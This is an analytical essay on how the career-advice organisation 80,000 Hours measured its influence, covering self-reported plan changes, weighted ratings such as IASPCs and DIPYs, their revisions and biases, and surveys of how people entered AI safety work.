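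This is a good way to find successes, but it makes the percentages almost meaningless as a description of users in general. The same is true of the 32% who said yes in 2014, when 80,000 Hours aimed the survey at people who had changed their plans and offered respondents a $100 prize draw.

Counting self-reported changes can also underestimate the total. By the end of 2013 more than 100,000 people had visited the website, and 80,000 Hours argued that many of them had probably changed their plans without telling anyone. The count also missed smaller effects. In the 2014 survey, 43 people who reported no change of plan volunteered that they had been influenced in some other way, and staff admitted that they should have asked everyone about other influences.

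Decisions unrelated to the advice can also change the count. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40% for eight months. 80,000 Hours says in *Our mistakes* that this may have damaged its evaluation, because people whose plans change are much more likely to fill in the survey if they get the newsletter. Asking podcast listeners to fill it in worked far less well. The recorded number of plan changes could therefore have fallen even if the advice was influencing as many people as before.

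### Intentions and actions

In 2014, 80,000 Hours asked people who had reported a change of plans whether they had followed through. Twenty-eight of them (44%) had taken significant steps, such as starting a new job or increasing their donations. Eight had taken small steps and two had run into difficulties. Another eight said it was too soon to tell, and 17 left the question blank, which staff took to mean the same thing.

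Of the 38 people who had something to report, about three-quarters had made significant progress. This is encouraging, but people who had given up had good reason to leave the question blank. Most of the changes were also less than two years old, so it is too early to know whether the new careers will last.

An 80,000 Hours staff member explained in *How do you decide who to advise?* that they contact the people who report the largest changes again around the end of each year, and have done so for several years with some of them. They can't do this for everyone because the survey gets more than 1,000 answers a year. The 2022 criteria address part of the problem with less work by counting only people who have already started a new job or course.

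### Whether users know what influenced them

Hanna could honestly answer yes to the 2014 question if the call had kept her from staying at the bank for life, or if it had only brought her move forward by a year. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the effect was large or small, and Hanna may not know either. In 2014, some respondents said they found it hard to separate the influence of 80,000 Hours from that of other EA organisations.

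The best evidence on whether these counts are accurate comes from Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving. Cotra contacted some of the people behind the most valuable plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for 80,000 Hours than the review had. Cotra estimated that its effect on the plan changes it tracked was half what the review had claimed.

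80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It concluded that it had been too ready to believe it had changed the long-term direction of people's careers, especially when they already had ties to the EA community, which on its own often helps people change careers. Staff spent about one person-year building new evaluation systems. They became much less willing to take such claims at face value and began work on a new case study template with more questions about other influences.

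Cotra's estimate concerns a small group of exceptional cases, and part of the error came from how staff interpreted what people told them, so it would be a mistake to halve every other count because of it. But staff had examined those cases far more closely than an ordinary yes in a survey, so there is little reason to think survey answers are more accurate.

### The wish to please

About a quarter of the 107 people counted by 2013 knew the staff personally, and many were supporters of the organisation. It is awkward to tell friends that their project made no difference. The requests to take part may add to the pressure. In one appeal, 80,000 Hours told users that it and its donors needed to know which programmes were helping people enough to be worth continuing. A user who wants the podcast to continue therefore has a reason to say that it changed their plans.

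In its 2014 analysis, 80,000 Hours accepted that it was more likely to have overstated its influence than understated it. But it noted that some people may understate its influence because they dislike admitting they were influenced or don't want to boast about their donations. It also argued that many of the new plans were too unusual to be a coincidence. About a third of the 107 were earning to give, which hardly anyone did outside effective altruism. This is a good reason to believe that somebody in the movement had influenced them, but it can't show that 80,000 Hours did.

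80,000 Hours has since tried to make criticism easier. In its invitation to the 2022 survey, it asked people how it had influenced them "for good and for bad", and it made every question optional. It has also used outside interviewers for its case studies of the largest changes, and people may find it easier to be frank with them.

### Changes that went badly

The 13 most valuable changes published in 2014 included Gleave's and that of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at MIT. He had been considering politics, journalism and academia, and 80,000 Hours persuaded him to lean towards earning to give. He expected to donate about $1 million a year within a few years and gave 80,000 Hours most of the credit. He went on to found the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

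Bankman-Fried's case was a significant plan change by either definition. Such a count can only add or remove people, so even a career that does great harm can't bring the total below zero. 80,000 Hours took down most of its references to Bankman-Fried and changed how it vets such stories. It also sometimes withdraws cases for ordinary reasons. In 2020 it removed one of its top plan changes because, on review, the case no longer met the criteria.

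Most harm is less dramatic. The 26 people who said in 2022 that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact often mentioned demoralisation or a job that didn't suit them. In a separate case, someone who had an advising call before 2019 published biology research to advance their career and later regretted it, fearing it might help others develop dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours says its advice in that call was too relaxed about the risks.

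Nearly 40 people reported a benefit for each one who reported harm, but 80,000 Hours warns against taking this ratio as accurate. Someone who left the field feeling like a failure has probably unsubscribed from the newsletter and probably doesn't want to spend 20 minutes on a survey. 80,000 Hours also emailed all past advisees and some rejected applicants, which gave it a chance of reaching such people. A separate response rate for each of those two groups would show how many did not respond.

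## Weighting plan changes by their value

A raw count of plan changes gives a student's change of degree course the same weight as a lawyer's move into AI policy. 80,000 Hours came to think some changes were more than 100 times as valuable as others, so in October 2015 it began scoring each change and adding up the scores. It called the total impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPCs).

The scores made 80,000 Hours' early growth look much less impressive. The first two rows below come from 80,000 Hours, and the third is the ratio between them.

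| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan changes recorded | 26 | 74 | 353 |
| Impact-adjusted total | 125 | 148.7 | 326.9 |
| Average score | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The number of plan changes grew almost fourteenfold in two years, but the weighted total grew less than threefold. Online content accounted for one of the 125 points in 2013 and almost half the points in 2015, so the organisation was reaching many more people but changing each of them less. The cost per plan change, calculated over the organisation's whole history, fell from £5,661 to £1,088, while the cost per weighted change fell only from £1,177 to £821.

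### The rating scale

The first scale had three scores: 0.1, 1 and 10. Staff defined a 1 as worth about as much as one more person taking the Giving What We Can pledge and donating a typical amount. A plan change scored 10 was one they would have traded for ten scored 1.

In 2017, staff decided that the top category grouped people whose value differed by a factor of at least 100. They added ratings of 100 and 1,000, and a year later they stopped recording 0.1s, which made up very little of the total. The examples below are typical of the 2018 scale, as 80,000 Hours described it.

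| Rating | In AI safety | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Having about a 10% chance of making a rated-10 change | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | Earning to give while on track to earn about $200,000 a year |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Earning to give with a realistic prospect of more than $1 million a year |

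On this scale, one new AI strategy researcher was worth about 100 new pledgers. The graduate student got a tenth of the researcher's rating mainly because staff thought such people had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a similar position. A large part of the total therefore reflected impact that staff hoped for but that had not yet happened. According to the *Annual review December 2017* (2017), more than 15 people were in graduate school aiming at technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours' advice. Of all the people with rated-10 changes that year, about 40% had started to have an impact, another 30% were still building skills or savings, and 30% had not passed any major milestone, such as getting a university place.

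The table has no separate multiplier for AI, but which jobs could earn a high rating depended on which problems the organisation thought mattered most. Todd reported that by the end of 2018, every rated-100 change and most of the rated-10s concerned global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as building the EA community. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum inferred that somebody giving $60,000 a year to global health or animal welfare would probably count as a single plan change. A staff member replied that the team would see such a donor as a significant success.

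In early 2020, 80,000 Hours informally polled several highly engaged members of the EA community, then asked its own staff the same questions. The community members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did.

### How staff arrived at a rating

A rating was supposed to include only the value that 80,000 Hours had added. Staff reduced it to account for the chance that the person would have made the change anyway, and again for the chance that they would have moved into an equally good role later. The combined reduction could be less than 20% or more than 80%.

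Caleb W, a former policy adviser in the New Zealand government, went to Georgetown University for a master's degree in security studies after getting advice. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. But he was already committed to reducing existential risk, and would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stayed in government with the same aim. We can therefore credit the advice only with the difference between two routes to similar work.

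A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the rating is to this discount. Suppose a move into AI policy would be worth 500 points if the advice were wholly responsible for it. Staff think there is a 50% chance that the person would have moved anyway, which leaves 250 points. They also think the person would have made an equally good move later, so they subtract 60% of the remainder and rate the change 100. If they had estimated the first chance at 90%, the result would have been 20 points, and they would probably have rated the change 10.

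Staff did most of the rating. For the most valuable changes, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and usually asked donors and organisations in the field for estimates. If the person had gone into AI safety research, they asked a couple of researchers to guess that person's potential. They spent far less time on small changes. In 2018 they skimmed the answers to surveys on the website for possible 10s, then estimated the number of 1s from a random sample of the rest.

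Todd presented Cullen's move into AI policy as a typical example of the group rated 100. Cullen had been planning to earn to give in corporate law or work on environmental or prison law. In a 2017 advising call, Peter McIntyre suggested AI policy and then introduced Cullen to people in the field, which led to an internship and a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI. People in the field told 80,000 Hours that Cullen was one of the most promising young researchers in long-term AI policy. Cullen and the staff both thought it quite unlikely that this would have happened without 80,000 Hours.

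Staff deliberately rated unproven changes lower than they thought the changes deserved, and revised the ratings as they learned more. They also unintentionally became stricter over time. In 2018 they concluded that they had undercounted that year's 10s by about 20% because their standard for a 10 had risen.

### When one person outweighs everyone else

In a hypothetical year with 60 changes rated 1, four rated 10 and one rated 100, the total is 200 points, and one person out of 65 accounts for half of it. Re-rating that person can change the total substantially, even if the other 64 ratings stay the same. If staff learn that the person would probably have made the move anyway and cut the rating to 10, the total drops to 110. If they decide instead that the person deserves a rating of 1,000, it rises to 1,100.

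Similarly, in 2017 one person's plan change got the first and only rating of 1,000. 80,000 Hours also valued its top changes in "donor dollars", the extra money that donors would have to give to similar causes to do as much good. It thought it would have valued this change at about $3 million in 2016, but in 2017 it raised the estimate to $20 million, with a range from $700,000 to $60 million. The increase was about half the combined value of its ten best changes, and this person's plan change accounted for 36% of the estimated value of more than 3,200 changes.

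In 2018 there was no second change of that size, and the number of new points fell by 23%, from 2,211 to 1,713. But the number of new changes rated 100 rose from two to ten, and without the one exceptional person, the total would have grown by about 30%. A manager could have judged 2018 better by reading the ten case studies than by comparing the point totals.

The choice of weights matters about as much. Staff didn't believe a change rated 100 was worth exactly 100 times as much as one rated 1. In 2018, their best guesses for the four ratings were 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 points. The annual total grew by 77% in 2016 under the original weights but by 15% under the best guesses, because most of that year's growth came from small changes.

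### The 2016 argument about costs

By November 2016, 80,000 Hours had recorded about 1,500 IASPCs, and it used this total to argue that it had justified its costs. It had spent about £700,000, or £470 per IASPC. Including the value of 28 person-years that staff, interns and volunteers could have used for other work, it estimated the full cost at about £1.5 million, or £1,000 per IASPC.

To estimate the benefits, it started with donations, which are easier to value than research careers. It counted 115 people who took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016 because of 80,000 Hours, and they made up 13% of that year's weighted total. Giving What We Can estimated that each pledge brought in an extra £58,000 for the charities it recommended. Even if all the other changes were worthless, the average IASPC would be worth 13% of £58,000, or £7,540, which is more than seven times its cost.

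This argument depends on the £58,000 figure. Whitfield's much later evaluation credited Giving What We Can with about $15,000 per pledger, or roughly £12,000. The later figure is based on different pledgers and methods, but if it were roughly right for 2016, the average IASPC would be worth about £1,500 by the same reasoning. That is still more than £1,000, but no longer by enough to make up for errors elsewhere.

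A second calculation used answers from 15 of the largest donors who were earning to give. They had given £2.3 million and attributed 29% of it to 80,000 Hours, and that share was less than half of what the organisation had cost. The benefit exceeded the cost only when the calculation included future donations. Adding what the donors planned to give by the end of 2019 raised it to 4.5 times the cost, and adding their lifetime pledges raised it to 12.7 times.

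80,000 Hours (2016) also reported in its annual review that its cost per IASPC had fallen almost threefold since the previous review. But roughly three-quarters of the extra points it recorded in 2016 came from an increase in changes rated 1. A year later, staff came to think that a change rated 10 was worth perhaps 100 changes rated 1. If they were right, the fall in cost was much less of an achievement than it seemed.

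### The 2017 grant

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published its first grant to 80,000 Hours, for $1,125,000, in May 2017. Its case for the grant began with the 1,500 IASPCs. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, checked some of the records behind them and was fairly confident that at least half of the IASPCs were meaningful and valuable (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Among those, he agreed with most of the ratings of 1, but would have rated the 10s somewhat higher and the 0.1s somewhat lower.

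If only half of the plan changes were real, each had cost about £940 in direct spending instead of £470. Beckstead still expected a good return. But Open Philanthropy found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they gave the organization too much credit. It also thought 80,000 Hours had understated how much the rest of the EA community had done, or would have done a little later. Many of the most significant successes seemed to have come from personal networking, which more money would probably not increase.

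Alongside the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 IASPCs for 2017, and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. The result was 1,205 on the scale in use when it made those forecasts, and roughly 2,400 with the new categories of 100 and 1,000. Whether 80,000 Hours missed the lower figure or roughly reached the higher one therefore depended on a change in the scale that had nothing to do with how many people the advice had reached.

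### The abandoned target

80,000 Hours aimed to triple its IASPCs in 2017, but this conflicted with its decision to concentrate on moving committed people into its highest-priority careers. The scale still stopped at 10, so it gave too little credit for the best changes. A change rated 10 took about two years from the time someone joined the newsletter, which was too long for new work to show up within the year. Many of the planned projects were also better suited to producing changes rated 1.

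Staff dropped the target halfway through the year and aimed for 40 rated-10 changes instead, and they recorded 50. They also replaced workshops with one-to-one advising after finding that an hour of advising produced more IASPCs. 80,000 Hours later listed the original target among its mistakes, saying it would have found some of these problems months earlier if it had thought more about its plans and metrics.

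When setting the 2018 target, staff estimated that the organisation would still collect about 1,100 points that year if they cut it back to one person who maintained the website and recorded plan changes. They aimed for twice that and got 1,713. If their estimate was right, the organisation would have collected nearly two-thirds of its 2018 points without most of that year's work, and a donor deciding whether to pay for another year should have looked mainly at the remaining 600 or so.

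### Careers that do harm

A rating, unlike a count, can be negative. 80,000 Hours began to record negative changes formally in 2018. By the end of that year it had rated four changes at −1 and one at −10. It withheld the details in case readers could identify the people. The five changes together took 14 points off a total of almost 6,000.

The true figure is probably much larger. Until 2018, the organisation had no section in its impact survey asking directly how it had made people's careers worse, and staff said they had probably missed other cases. A few cases can also account for most of the harm, just as they can for most of the benefit. A single change rated −1,000 would have cancelled half the points for a typical year.

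In 2017, 80,000 Hours worried that its articles might encourage unqualified people to go into AI policy, where they could start harmful projects and make it harder for others to coordinate. It also feared sending people into AI safety research that was too competitive for them, where they might burn out or lose faith in the whole project.

80,000 Hours changed its advice on who was suited to technical research. In early 2018, some key people in the field told staff that a newcomer should be good enough to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, but remained unsure. Some of the people it had advised in 2017 were already following the older, more lenient advice. Staff thought that most of them still had good alternatives, such as AI policy or engineering.

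Some of the changes that staff considered their greatest successes might have done harm. The second most valuable change on the 2017 list had a best estimate of $3 million, with a range from a loss of $300,000 to a gain of $20 million. The range for another of the ten also went below zero.

### DIPYs and CBPCs

80,000 Hours replaced its impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC) metric in 2019 because Ajeya Cotra's follow-up interviews suggested that the organization had overstated its effect by a factor of two. Five of the 21 plan changes rated 100 or more at the end of 2018 no longer qualified under a stricter standard.

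80,000 Hours also found errors in its reasoning. When it credited itself with getting someone into a field two years early, it hadn't properly subtracted the skills and contacts the person would have gained in those two years. It had also been confused about how to count the work people gave up, probably in a way that made the advice look more cost-effective. The ratings didn't all follow the same standard. Many donors didn't find the IASPC useful, and it often didn't help staff set priorities.

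Staff had already begun to think in years of work as well as points. In the 2018 review, Todd judged that the median plan change rated 100 added at least a year of labour to a top problem, and that this labour was about as effective as a year of work by 80,000 Hours' own staff. Producing one such change had taken about 0.45 staff years. If Cotra's correction applied evenly, the minimum benefit would fall to half a year, barely more than the staff time spent.

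The new unit for the biggest changes was the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year, or DIPY. 80,000 Hours released the review that introduced it in April 2020. The name contains the ingredients, and a simple way to combine them is:

*DIPYs = extra years × share of peak productivity × impact adjustment × time discount*

Hanna's call added an expected 2.8 years of work in AI security. If she is half as productive in those years as at her peak, they equal 1.4 peak years. If her kind of work is half as valuable as the benchmark, that becomes 0.7. Taking off a fifth because the work lies in the future leaves 0.56 DIPYs. These figures are invented, but the method has an advantage over a rating of 10 or 100, because a reader who disagrees with one step can change that number and see how the result changes.

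80,000 Hours designed the criteria-based plan change, or CBPC, for the much larger number of less dramatic cases. It wanted a measure that was quicker and more transparent, and on which different raters would agree more often. Under the 30% rule of the 2022 user survey, Hanna's move to the security group would count as one CBPC if she estimated a 30% chance that it depended on 80,000 Hours, and as zero if she estimated 25%. Raters don't have to assess the value of the job, which is the hardest judgement, but this means that CBPCs share the main weakness of the raw count.

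Besides its 188 CBPCs, 80,000 Hours recorded a net 11 new top plan changes in 2020. Todd's estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018 and 2019 was 20% lower than the estimate made a year earlier, while the estimate for 2016 and 2017 had risen. Todd concluded that neither 2018 nor 2019 had matched 2017, despite higher budgets, and suspected that rapid audience growth up to 2017 had given a one-off boost. Todd still thought that cost-effectiveness at the time justified expanding.

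### What was wrong with DIPYs

The staff member who ran the evaluation later said it would be natural to want a single number that 80,000 Hours could treat the way a company treats revenue. The DIPY was the closest they had come, but it had major problems.

Value-weighted plan changes lag the advice by years, which can make recent advising look less productive than it was. Under the older points system, people advised between 2014 and 2016 had produced about 1.0 IASPC per hour of advising by the end of 2018, those advised in 2017 (from June on) about 0.7, and those advised in 2018 only 0.3. But on average 1.2 years passed between the advice and a rating of 100, and sometimes more than three. When 80,000 Hours compared groups at the same length of time after advising, as far as its data allowed, it found no clear trend.

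DIPYs also take hundreds of hours to put together. A full-time adviser in 2018 had about 900 hours a year for advising, including preparation and follow-up, so 300 hours of evaluation would use a third of that time.

Raters often disagreed with one another, and the same person could give a different answer at a different time. Multiplying estimates together makes these differences larger. If two people differ by a factor of two, always in the same direction, on each of the four numbers in Hanna's calculation, their results will differ by a factor of 16. People without inside knowledge find these judgements especially hard to assess.

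Most of the evidence came from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, so interviewees' wish to please could distort it, as it can survey answers. The organisation can't publish the case studies because they contain private information about identifiable people. In 2017 and 2018, it offered more detail to anyone considering a donation of more than $100,000. Smaller donors and people deciding whether to apply for a call had to trust the ratings without that detail.

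Finally, DIPYs captured only a small part of 80,000 Hours' effects. They left out wider consequences such as its influence on the culture of the EA community, which the organisation thought might matter more in the long run than short-term plan changes.

### The value of work on AI

An outside critic of the DIPY, looking at it as a funder might, thought the impact adjustment was probably the largest source of uncertainty. Causes can differ in value by many orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks AGI isn't coming, or isn't dangerous, may value a career in AI safety at zero. Someone who takes the danger seriously may give it a negative value, fearing that drawing talented people into AI increases the danger, for example if they end up helping a company build powerful systems sooner.

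In Hanna's case, changing the adjustment from 0.5 to 5 gives 5.6 DIPYs, while an adjustment of 0 gives none and −0.5 gives a loss of 0.56. Further interviews with Hanna would not settle which is right, because she is an expert on her own plans but has no special knowledge of how much AI security work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Nor would interviews with the AI strategy researcher at OpenAI settle the value of that job. Some people worried about AI think it is well worth 100 points, while others think it contributes to the problem.

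80,000 Hours had accepted much of this before the DIPY existed. In 2017, it wrote that its donor-dollar estimates were useful only to people who broadly shared its views on which problems to work on, and suggested that donors make their own estimates. It added that donors with other priorities could still find some value in its top plan changes, because these included careers in global poverty and animal welfare.

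That second reply is now much weaker. In 2025, the organisation announced its focus on AGI in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*. It said that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now came from helping AGI go well, and that it would do little or no research into careers in other areas. A donor who places no value on AI work would therefore now find little of value in the total.

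The criticism matters more to a funder choosing between career advice and malaria nets than to managers comparing advising with the podcast, since advising and the podcast both lead people into similar AI safety jobs.

### Adjusted placements

Some other organisations have built their own weighted measures. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people into work that protects animals, uses an "importance- and counterfactuals-adjusted placement". Like the IASPC, it is meant to adjust for how much the work matters and what would have happened otherwise. But it starts from a placement, meaning a job or similar position that someone has obtained, whereas 80,000 Hours could give points for a plan.

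Hanna would have earned IASPC points when she wrote that she meant to leave banking. A measure based on placements would not count her until the security group hired her the following April. Such a measure is slower, but harder to inflate with intentions that people don't act on. An organisation that works only on animal welfare avoids having to compare a career in AI with one in animal advocacy. It still has to decide how much more a director is worth than a junior campaigner, and whether the employer would otherwise have found someone just as good.

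Impact Academy, which runs programmes for people seeking high-impact careers, based its metric partly on the IASPC. It was dissatisfied with the common practice of counting "highly engaged" members of the EA community, because this scores each person either 0 or 1 and overemphasises involvement with the community. Its own metric has one rubric for objective, observable outputs and another for how far someone follows its principles. Staff use these to estimate the person's expected contribution, then adjust the estimate for what the person would have done otherwise. Written rubrics should help raters agree, but the adjustment requires the same kind of guess that caused so much trouble for 80,000 Hours.

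### Using several kinds of evidence

80,000 Hours no longer relies on one number. Its review of 2022 lists six kinds of evidence that it weighs against one another: Open Philanthropy's survey of people in the field, the EA Survey, its own user survey, the in-depth case studies that produce DIPYs, data on how people use its services, and impressions of the quality of its published work.

80,000 Hours had last analysed the case studies in 2020, and its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gave no newer DIPYs. The case studies therefore cover careers that changed before most of today's AI safety jobs existed. The first two items on the list have an advantage over the case studies, because other organisations run them and many respondents have never spoken to an 80,000 Hours adviser.

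## Surveys of how people came to AI safety

An organisation that surveys its own users mostly hears from people it has reached. An evaluator can instead survey people who work in AI safety, or seem likely to, and ask how they got there. This can include people who came in through a novel or a flatmate, so the evaluator can see how often career advice comes up compared with other influences.

Coefficient Giving ran two such surveys, in 2020 and 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has asked the wider EA community similar questions for years. 80,000 Hours did well in all of these surveys, but the share of people who named it ranged from about one in six to three in five.

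### The invitation-only survey of 2020

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found respondents for the 2020 survey by asking well-connected people in technical AI safety, biosecurity, EA community building and similar fields to recommend others, rather than by taking volunteers. It wanted people who did, or hoped to do, the work it considered most important for humanity's long-term future, and whose careers looked unusually valuable. As a rough standard, the recommender should think that losing the person from the field for good would be worse than their second-favourite organisation losing a one-off $150,000 donation. Open Philanthropy also looked for people whose careers had come to seem much more promising since mid-2017, because it wanted to know what had worked recently.

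The survey invited 242 people and 217 replied, about 90%. That rate is very high for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, even with a $200 payment, and it largely removes the worry that only enthusiasts answered. But the recommenders decided who could answer, and some of them worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Leaders of several of those organisations, including 80,000 Hours, also commented on the design.

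The respondents were unusual even within effective altruism. Open Philanthropy found that 44% had attended one of 15 top universities as undergraduates, compared with about 15% of people in the 2019 EA Survey. Some worked on AI, others worked on biosecurity or expanding the EA movement, and a substantial fraction had not decided between several kinds of work.

The questionnaire first asked respondents, without mentioning any organisation, to list whatever had increased the good they expected to do since the age of 11, compared with siblings or classmates who had started out in similar circumstances. They then picked the four most important items. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism, rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most.

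Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four scores.

| Score | What respondents did | How staff calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Picked four influences of any kind | Each item's share of all 867 picks |
| Mentions | Wrote freely about what had influenced them | Share of respondents who mentioned the item |
| Impact points | Rated the 34 listed items | Each item's share of the net points |
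| Top influences | Named three of the listed items | Each item's share of all those named |

An answer of "slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the matching answers for hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use "helped a lot" for only three items. If two people said an organisation had helped them a lot, five said it had helped and three said it had slightly hindered them, it would get 20 + 15 − 3 = 32 points. With different values, an organisation that slightly helped many people could overtake one that helped a few people a lot.

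Staff also calculated a weighted version of each score. They set each respondent's weight by guessing, with help from advisers, how much good that person's career would do. Someone with a weight of 200 counted as much as two people with a weight of 100. Weighting made a large difference for OpenAI, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. It made a moderate difference for most other items. The weights depend on a few people's judgement of what a career is worth, a weakness they share with 80,000 Hours' own ratings of plan changes.

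### Where 80,000 Hours ranked

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists 80,000 Hours among the influences that did well on several measures. The others were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, deliberately did not rank them.

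Some of the ranking is still visible. Local EA groups ranked first on one of the two weighted scores from open questions and tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the other. On the two scores from the printed list, local groups ranked fourth and seventh. No item on the list got more than 10% of the impact points, so 80,000 Hours got at most 10%.

When someone named 80,000 Hours' coaching as a top factor, staff usually gave half the credit to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach, which lowered the organisation's score. This split is sensible for comparing organisations with individuals, but measuring what the advising service achieved requires adding the coach's half back.

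The list had its most striking effect on Open Philanthropy's own rank, which was first or second when respondents could see its name and 13th or 15th when they had to recall it unprompted. Staff advised readers to mostly ignore this rank, because respondents might have been crediting Open Philanthropy for other organisations it funded, and because respondents knew that it was running the survey and could see who gave each answer.

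Some respondents also contradicted themselves. Staff looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named one organisation, work or meeting place among their four top factors, but chose another over it when shown the list. Someone asked "did this organisation help you?" may instead answer whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten, and staff could not say which answers were more accurate. They recommended giving all four scores about equal weight.

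About half of the 867 top factors had no clear connection with effective altruism. People wrote answers like "my mom" and "inherent altruism". An adviser can't claim credit for either, though both may help explain why someone sought advice.

The results also reflect an earlier period than the survey's date suggests. Respondents had first heard about EA ideas in 2015 on average, and often took another two to four years to become involved enough for a recommender to notice them. Rose thought most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. 80,000 Hours held 284 advising calls in 2020 and 1,317 in 2024, so the results reflect its advising service when it was much smaller.

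### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023 and published some of the results in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. "Capacity building" is roughly what 80,000 Hours calls fieldbuilding. Respondents again listed their four most important influences without prompting, and staff sorted 329 people's answers into categories. The figures below are a selection.

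| Influence | People who listed it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents listed at least one organisation or programme that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. The team takes this as evidence that careers are not too chaotic to influence deliberately. If chance meetings and personality explained nearly everything, few people would have listed a funded programme when they could name only four items.

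That argument is reasonable, but the 60% depends partly on how many organisations the team funds. It supports MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many university groups, among others. If it had funded only half of them, fewer people would have listed something it funded, even though the organisations would have had the same influence. The figure shows that people in the field often credit the kind of programme that Coefficient Giving funds, but not how many of those programmes would have found the money elsewhere.

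The sample also favoured such programmes. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, people who did capacity building, and promising people early in their careers. Some already worked on global catastrophic risks, and the others seemed relatively likely to. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The team says it tries to correct for some of this in its own use of the data, but the published table gives unadjusted counts.

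The order of the table also depends on the categories. Staff counted all university groups as one item but counted each writer separately. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander had 101 mentions in total, compared with 82 for university groups. Some people may have listed more than one of these writers, so we can't convert that total into a share of respondents. But a single row for "books and blogs" might well have been at the top of the table.

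The 20% who listed 80,000 Hours were 66 of 329 people. Each person could list up to four influences, so if everyone listed four, 80,000 Hours made up 66 of the 1,316 influences listed, or 5%. Nearly all of those 66 people probably thought three other things also mattered a great deal to their careers.

Most of the influences in the 2023 survey date from 2020 to 2022. MATS started in that period, which helps to explain why so few people listed it. Before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, but now it is more common to encounter AI safety directly. For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should prepare for a job, and the leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often. Although they were recommending a route rather than describing their own, BlueDot and MATS would probably be much more prominent in a survey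 of recent recruits than they were in 2023. We can't tell from these figures whether 80,000 Hours would still get 20%.

### How others retell the result

In its article on fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours describes the respondents as several hundred people "in the field" and says that "over 60%" of them said a particular fieldbuilding project played a major part in their choice of path. The original figure was 60%, it covered people who were only likely to enter the field, and it referred to projects that the funder supported. 80,000 Hours mentions none of the problems with the sample. It uses the figure to support its view that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without active fieldbuilding, but the survey can't establish that causal claim.

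*Help us launch AI safety university groups*, an appeal for help finding student founders, describes university groups as the most common career influence in the 2023 survey. They do rank first in the survey's table, but only when all the groups are counted together, and three-quarters of respondents didn't list one. Neither retelling is badly wrong, but both come from people who want more of the activity in question, and both omit caveats that would have made the number less persuasive.

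### Two careers

Coefficient Giving can't publish what people wrote in the survey, so for its 2026 post, the author asked some people who seemed to be doing valuable work how they got there. The author calls the selection somewhat cherry-picked. These accounts can't show how common any route is, but they do show that a list of four influences captures little of how a career develops.

Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came across LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through Harry Potter fan fiction. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR, a summer programme on clear thinking. At Cambridge he made friends in the EA group and began to feel that he should perhaps act on these ideas in his career. He still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague".

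In his second year, Nanda had a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who persuaded him to gather information about AI safety instead of waiting until he was sure he wanted to do it for life. The adviser also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't had the initiative to contact.

He didn't switch then. He planned to do a master's degree, which the pandemic made unappealing, and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on three AI safety internships. One was "kind of useless" in direct impact, but together they convinced him that he had realistic job options. Anthropic then offered him a job, and he found a mentor and a kind of research that suited him there. From that point he thought it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay.

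It is unclear how much the call mattered. Nanda remembers specific advice from it and later followed that advice by using the internships to explore, but a friend in Cambridge might have told him the same thing a few months later. He might also have done the master's degree and gone to Jane Street despite the call if the pandemic had not happened.

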